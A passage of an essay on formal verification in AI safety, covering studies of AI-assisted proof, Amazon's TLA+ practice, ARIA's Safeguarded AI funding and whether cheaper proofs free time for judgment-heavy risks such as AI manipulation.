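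The tools raised the chance of a fully correct answer by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. They had no significant effect on time. Participants with the tools took an estimated seven minutes or so longer per problem, but the interval ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so the data are consistent with either a large saving or a large loss. The experiment included only 42 attempts and used tools from the summer of 2025, so it can't show how much time today's AI agents would save. Participants with the tools produced better formalizations, but there is no sign that they gained time for other work.

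### What comes out when people write a specification

The evidence is better for the claim that writing a specification exposes disagreements and hidden assumptions. Cook gave the example of a common compliance rule that all data "at rest" must be encrypted. To prove that a system obeys it, engineers have to define both "encrypted" and "at rest." A careless definition of encryption would allow a toy cipher from a cereal box. Data could also circle the world through network cables without ever being stored on a disk, and the people who wrote the rule may never have considered whether that counts as "at rest."

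Cook said getting the specification right was by far the hardest part of the work, and recalled spending a lot of time on shuttle buses between buildings, trying to get teams to agree. Engineers also disagree about bugs. When Cook shows three of them a fault in their system, typically one accepts it and the other two say it could never happen, and often only a working attack resolves the disagreement.

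Newcombe and colleagues report a similar case, in which one engineer's specification revealed no bugs in an algorithm but several important ambiguities in its documentation. They also found that TLA+ changed the order in which engineers think about a design. Engineers usually design for the case where everything works, then try to imagine what might go wrong, and stop well before they reach rare combinations of events. With TLA+ they begin by stating what has to go right, including all their assumptions about networks and disks.

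Much of this benefit comes before anyone proves anything. Newcombe and colleagues found that rewriting part of a prose design in TLA+ often gave important insights, even when nobody wrote a full specification or ran the model checker. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a method that takes even less work. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. The tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Each answer eliminates some of the candidates.

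In a study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they correctly judged from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less mentally demanding. They only had to approve or reject a few examples. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that a funder who wants people to notice their disagreements could pay for specifications without paying for proofs.

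Proof still helps, because a proof can't be completed until someone has written down every assumption it depends on. Three engineers can all assume that messages always arrive in order without noticing. A proof that relies on this assumption will fail until somebody states it, and then another engineer can object.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

The disagreements at Amazon were mostly about what engineers meant. When an AI system controls a power grid, people may also want different things, and clarifying what they mean won't make them agree. ARIA planned for this in Safeguarded AI, and in October 2024 it offered £3.4 million to economists, lawyers and other social scientists for work on who should decide what a specification requires, and how.

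One of the topics was the societal risk curve, which engineers already use for nuclear power and aviation. Let F be the expected number of accidents a year that kill at least N people. A rule might require

F ≤ 0.01/N,

and a stricter one might require

F ≤ 0.01/N².

A safety standard might limit the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people to 0.01/N or to 0.01/N² (the numbers are invented). Both limits allow one fatal accident a century. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, 0.01/N allows one every 100,000 years, while 0.01/N² allows one every 100 million years. A verifier could check a system against either limit, but to choose between them, people have to decide how much worse it is for 1,000 people to die together than in 1,000 separate accidents.

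ARIA chose six teams for this work. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads a project on combining different people's safety preferences, using the mathematics of voting. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on writing specifications through public deliberation. Other teams study how to make AI follow the law and how organisations that develop advanced AI should govern themselves.

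Some of these questions resemble those critics say provable safety neglects. Ammann asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the ways people hold them accountable, which is a question about the concentration of power. ARIA was also willing to accept legal procedures and philosophical insights as results, so the teams didn't have to express every answer mathematically.

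But the social scientists could have studied most of these questions without proofs. The programme gives them a way to apply the answers. If a public assembly settles on a risk curve, engineers can put it in a specification and use a verifier to check that a system meets it. The assembly's other conclusions, such as who deserves to profit from the system, are harder to enforce this way and easier for engineers to set aside.

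### Can people review a specification?

The attention argument depends on people being able to review a specification well once they have time to do it. Collins and colleagues found that some of their participants proved the wrong thing. One problem asked for the whole numbers x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are exactly the numbers of the form 5n + 2. One participant proved that every solution has this form, but not that every number of this form is a solution. Lean accepted the proof because it was correct, but a human grader noticed that half the answer was missing.

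Experts can miss the same kind of mistake. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but it didn't require the result to include every shared element, so a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy it.

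An automatic check found the error. Lahiri proposes measuring two properties of a specification against a set of examples whose correct outputs people already know. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct outputs. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3, which GPT-4's specification accepts. Suppose we alter the output in four ways:

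| Altered output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification for this example is sound but only 50% complete. The corrected version, which requires the result to contain an element if and only if both lists do, is 100% complete. In a larger set of specifications, the automatic check found three that experts had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

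A team can use the measure before writing any code, but the result depends heavily on the examples. If nobody includes a list with repeated elements, the score can be high even if the specification handles them incorrectly. The altered outputs also have to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A user can supply as many correct examples as the measure needs for a sorting program, but users may disagree even about the examples for "this AI doesn't manipulate people".

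Specialists don't yet agree on what makes a specification good. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) reports on a week-long seminar in September 2025 whose participants found they didn't share a definition of "specification". One group concluded that the field lacks common definitions of quality and that universities teach too little about checking a formal model against the real world. That check can be a large task. Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at Princeton, presented a formal model of computer networks in which 62% of the code existed only to validate the model.

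Wording also affects how easily people understand a specification. The rule "it must never happen that the machine is running and the door is not closed" means the same as "if the machine is running, the door is closed", but most people will find the second version easier. Chechik and colleagues describe an experiment with 181 participants in which removing negations and using fewer logical operators were among the changes that most improved understanding of formulas. A tool can make such changes automatically, and one such tool helped in a follow-up experiment with 57 people. Better notation therefore makes specifications easier to review, but, as Dodds argued, most systems have no specification to review.

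A passing proof might also make reviewers careless. Rae and Alexander's accident cases make this plausible, and Collins and colleagues saw one participant hand over almost everything to AI, telling a coding assistant to "finish this" eight times in five minutes and accepting seven of the results outright. Five of the seven participants, however, did most of the work themselves and regularly rejected suggestions. All the participants were also deciding whether to trust AI's suggestions, not how carefully to read a specification after a program had been proved to meet it. A direct test would be to give two groups the same flawed specification, tell only one group that a program had been proved to meet it, and count how many people in each group found the flaw.

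### When AI writes the specification too

AI will increasingly draft the specifications that reviewers read, so a finished proof would justify only partial confidence, as with Linux. Such drafts can still be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed.

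Cook described an Amazon product that turns a written policy, such as a company's rules on family leave, into a draft set of logical rules. To help customers check a draft they can't read, it works out the unusual cases and shows what result the rules give in each one. A manager who has never studied logic can still see that an employee who adopted a child last month should have qualified. If a result is wrong, the manager explains why in ordinary language and the AI revises the rules.

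Later, when someone asks a question about the policy, the product translates the question into logic several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent. If one translation refers to a first-class ticket and another to a coach ticket, the product can ask which the person meant. This check catches ambiguity well, but it misses the error when a model misreads a question the same way every time, because the translations agree. Participants in the seminar that Chechik and colleagues describe worried about similar errors when one model writes both the code and the specification, and they recommended using several different models.

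At the same seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented an experiment in which people and teams of AI agents designed search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote specifications that were correct in form, but they often settled on details too early or changed the meaning of terms along the way. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions". People handled the early uncertainty better, reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable before they wrote anything formal.

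More recent experience also suggests that people are still needed at this step. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that used AI to translate research in economics and computer science into Lean. The project took about 30 sessions and more than 2,000 user prompts between late April and early June 2026. One lesson was that people matter most where a paper's informal claims become formal statements. An unusual weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the first draft of the account from its own session logs.

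These findings partly fit the attention argument, because they show effort moving from proofs to specifications. But that effort isn't yet available for other risks. Someone who spends a month deciding what a firewall should block is exercising judgment, and learns little about how to stop an AI system from manipulating voters.

### Where the saved time goes

The example with 100 researcher-years shows how much depends on this. A funder who spent 60 years on the specifiable risk and 40 on the judgment-heavy risk was left with a total loss of 54.6. Suppose AI now makes proof four times cheaper, so that the loss remaining from the specifiable risk after e researcher-years is

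20 · exp(−e/5)

instead of 20 · exp(−e/20). Fifteen years of work now give the same protection as 60 did before, which frees 45.

| What happens to the 45 freed years | Years on specifiable risk | Years on judgment-heavy risk | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go to the judgment-heavy risk | 15 | 85 | 35.2 |
| Half go to the judgment-heavy risk | 37.5 | 62.5 | 42.8 |
| All stay in proof work | 60 | 40 | 53.6 |

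Reducing the work that proof requires would cut the total loss by more than a third if all the freed years go to the judgment-heavy risk, but by only about 2% if they all stay in proof work, because the specifiable risk was almost gone already. Moving half of them brings the loss to 42.8, barely below the 43.3 the funder could have reached without any improvement in proof by choosing the 20/80 split.

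The gain is smaller if reviewing specifications takes 15 of the freed years and only the other 30 go to the judgment-heavy risk. The total loss is then 40.7. The gain also shrinks if all 45 years go to that risk but the verification specialists are only half as effective as people already in the field, which makes the total loss 43.8. If they are only a tenth as effective, the loss is 52.3 and nearly all the benefit disappears.

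The example understates the benefits of cheaper proof. It assumes a single specifiable risk that researchers eventually exhaust, but cheaper proof would also let them protect hospitals, water companies and other systems that nobody could afford to verify before. Cook said there is always more to prove, because even with a perfect tool for answering questions about a program, people would never run out of questions to ask. Cook also said that as the cost falls, Amazon teams that hadn't used these methods are starting to. That is good for security, but it creates more proof work, which can take up the time that cheaper proof saves.

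People who do this work would like to hand over the routine parts and keep the rest. Collins and colleagues surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025, and 27 gave usable answers about how they wanted to work with AI. About 70% wanted it to automate core parts of translating mathematics into formal language, but only 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs. Two-thirds wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control. The respondents volunteered through social media, mailing lists and their professors, so they may not be typical. They also wanted to keep control over mathematics specifically, and the survey doesn't show that they would use any time saved to study AI deception.

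Amazon's experience is better evidence of what organisations do. Brooker and Desai write that formal checks allow cautious engineers to be bolder. One team modelled how Amazon's Aurora database commits transactions and found a way to cut the communication from two network round trips to one and a half without losing safety. Another team sped up an encryption routine by as much as 94% and proved that the faster version was correct. According to Cook, teams that had already built proofs around their software can now let AI write code and release it, and they don't often have to withdraw it.

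Amazon therefore used much of its extra confidence to make products faster and cheaper. That makes sense for a company whose customers pay for speed. An AI company might do the same. If a proof showed that a new model couldn't break out of its container, managers could give the safety team more time to study manipulation, or they could release the model a month earlier.

Amazon also offers some evidence for the defenders. In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues admitted that their specifications missed an important kind of failure. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and customers send 800. After a brief pause, customers' computers start resending every late request, which raises the load to 1,600. The server then falls further behind, the requests keep repeating, and the slowdown continues long after the pause. The server never gives a wrong answer, so it may meet its specification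 while customers find it useless.

Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict such failures with a formal model. About a decade later, Brooker and Desai reported that Amazon was increasingly using simulations to study them, sometimes built from models that engineers had written for formal checking. Engineers who had dealt with many of the specifiable errors did turn to a harder problem, but it caused outages for paying customers, so Amazon had a strong reason to pursue it whether or not formal methods had saved anyone time.

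Managers made most of these decisions. Newcombe and colleagues say that Amazon's engineers had almost no spare time for a new method unless they urgently needed one, and some learned TLA+ on evenings and weekends. Use of TLA+ spread after early successes persuaded senior managers to set aside engineering time for it in their annual plans. If the managers had wanted that time spent on something else, the engineers could have done little about it.

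The closest thing to a direct test in AI safety is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. When AI progress freed £18 million, ARIA moved it into tools for formal methods. Those tools include ways for people to question and audit specifications, so some of the money may have supported judgment. But ARIA announced only £4.4 million for the social scientists, including £1 million for a later phase, or about 7% of the programme's £59 million.

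The attention argument therefore depends on who controls the time saved and what they want to do with it. A researcher who is free to choose might follow a hard question for its own sake. A manager with a product to release has other priorities. A grant that pays for verified components gives its holders the same incentive as the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however easy each component becomes to verify. A funder who wants easier proof to help with other risks could write that into the grant, for example by letting a team that finishes early spend its remaining months on a danger it could not specify, or by giving the unspent money to people who already study that danger.
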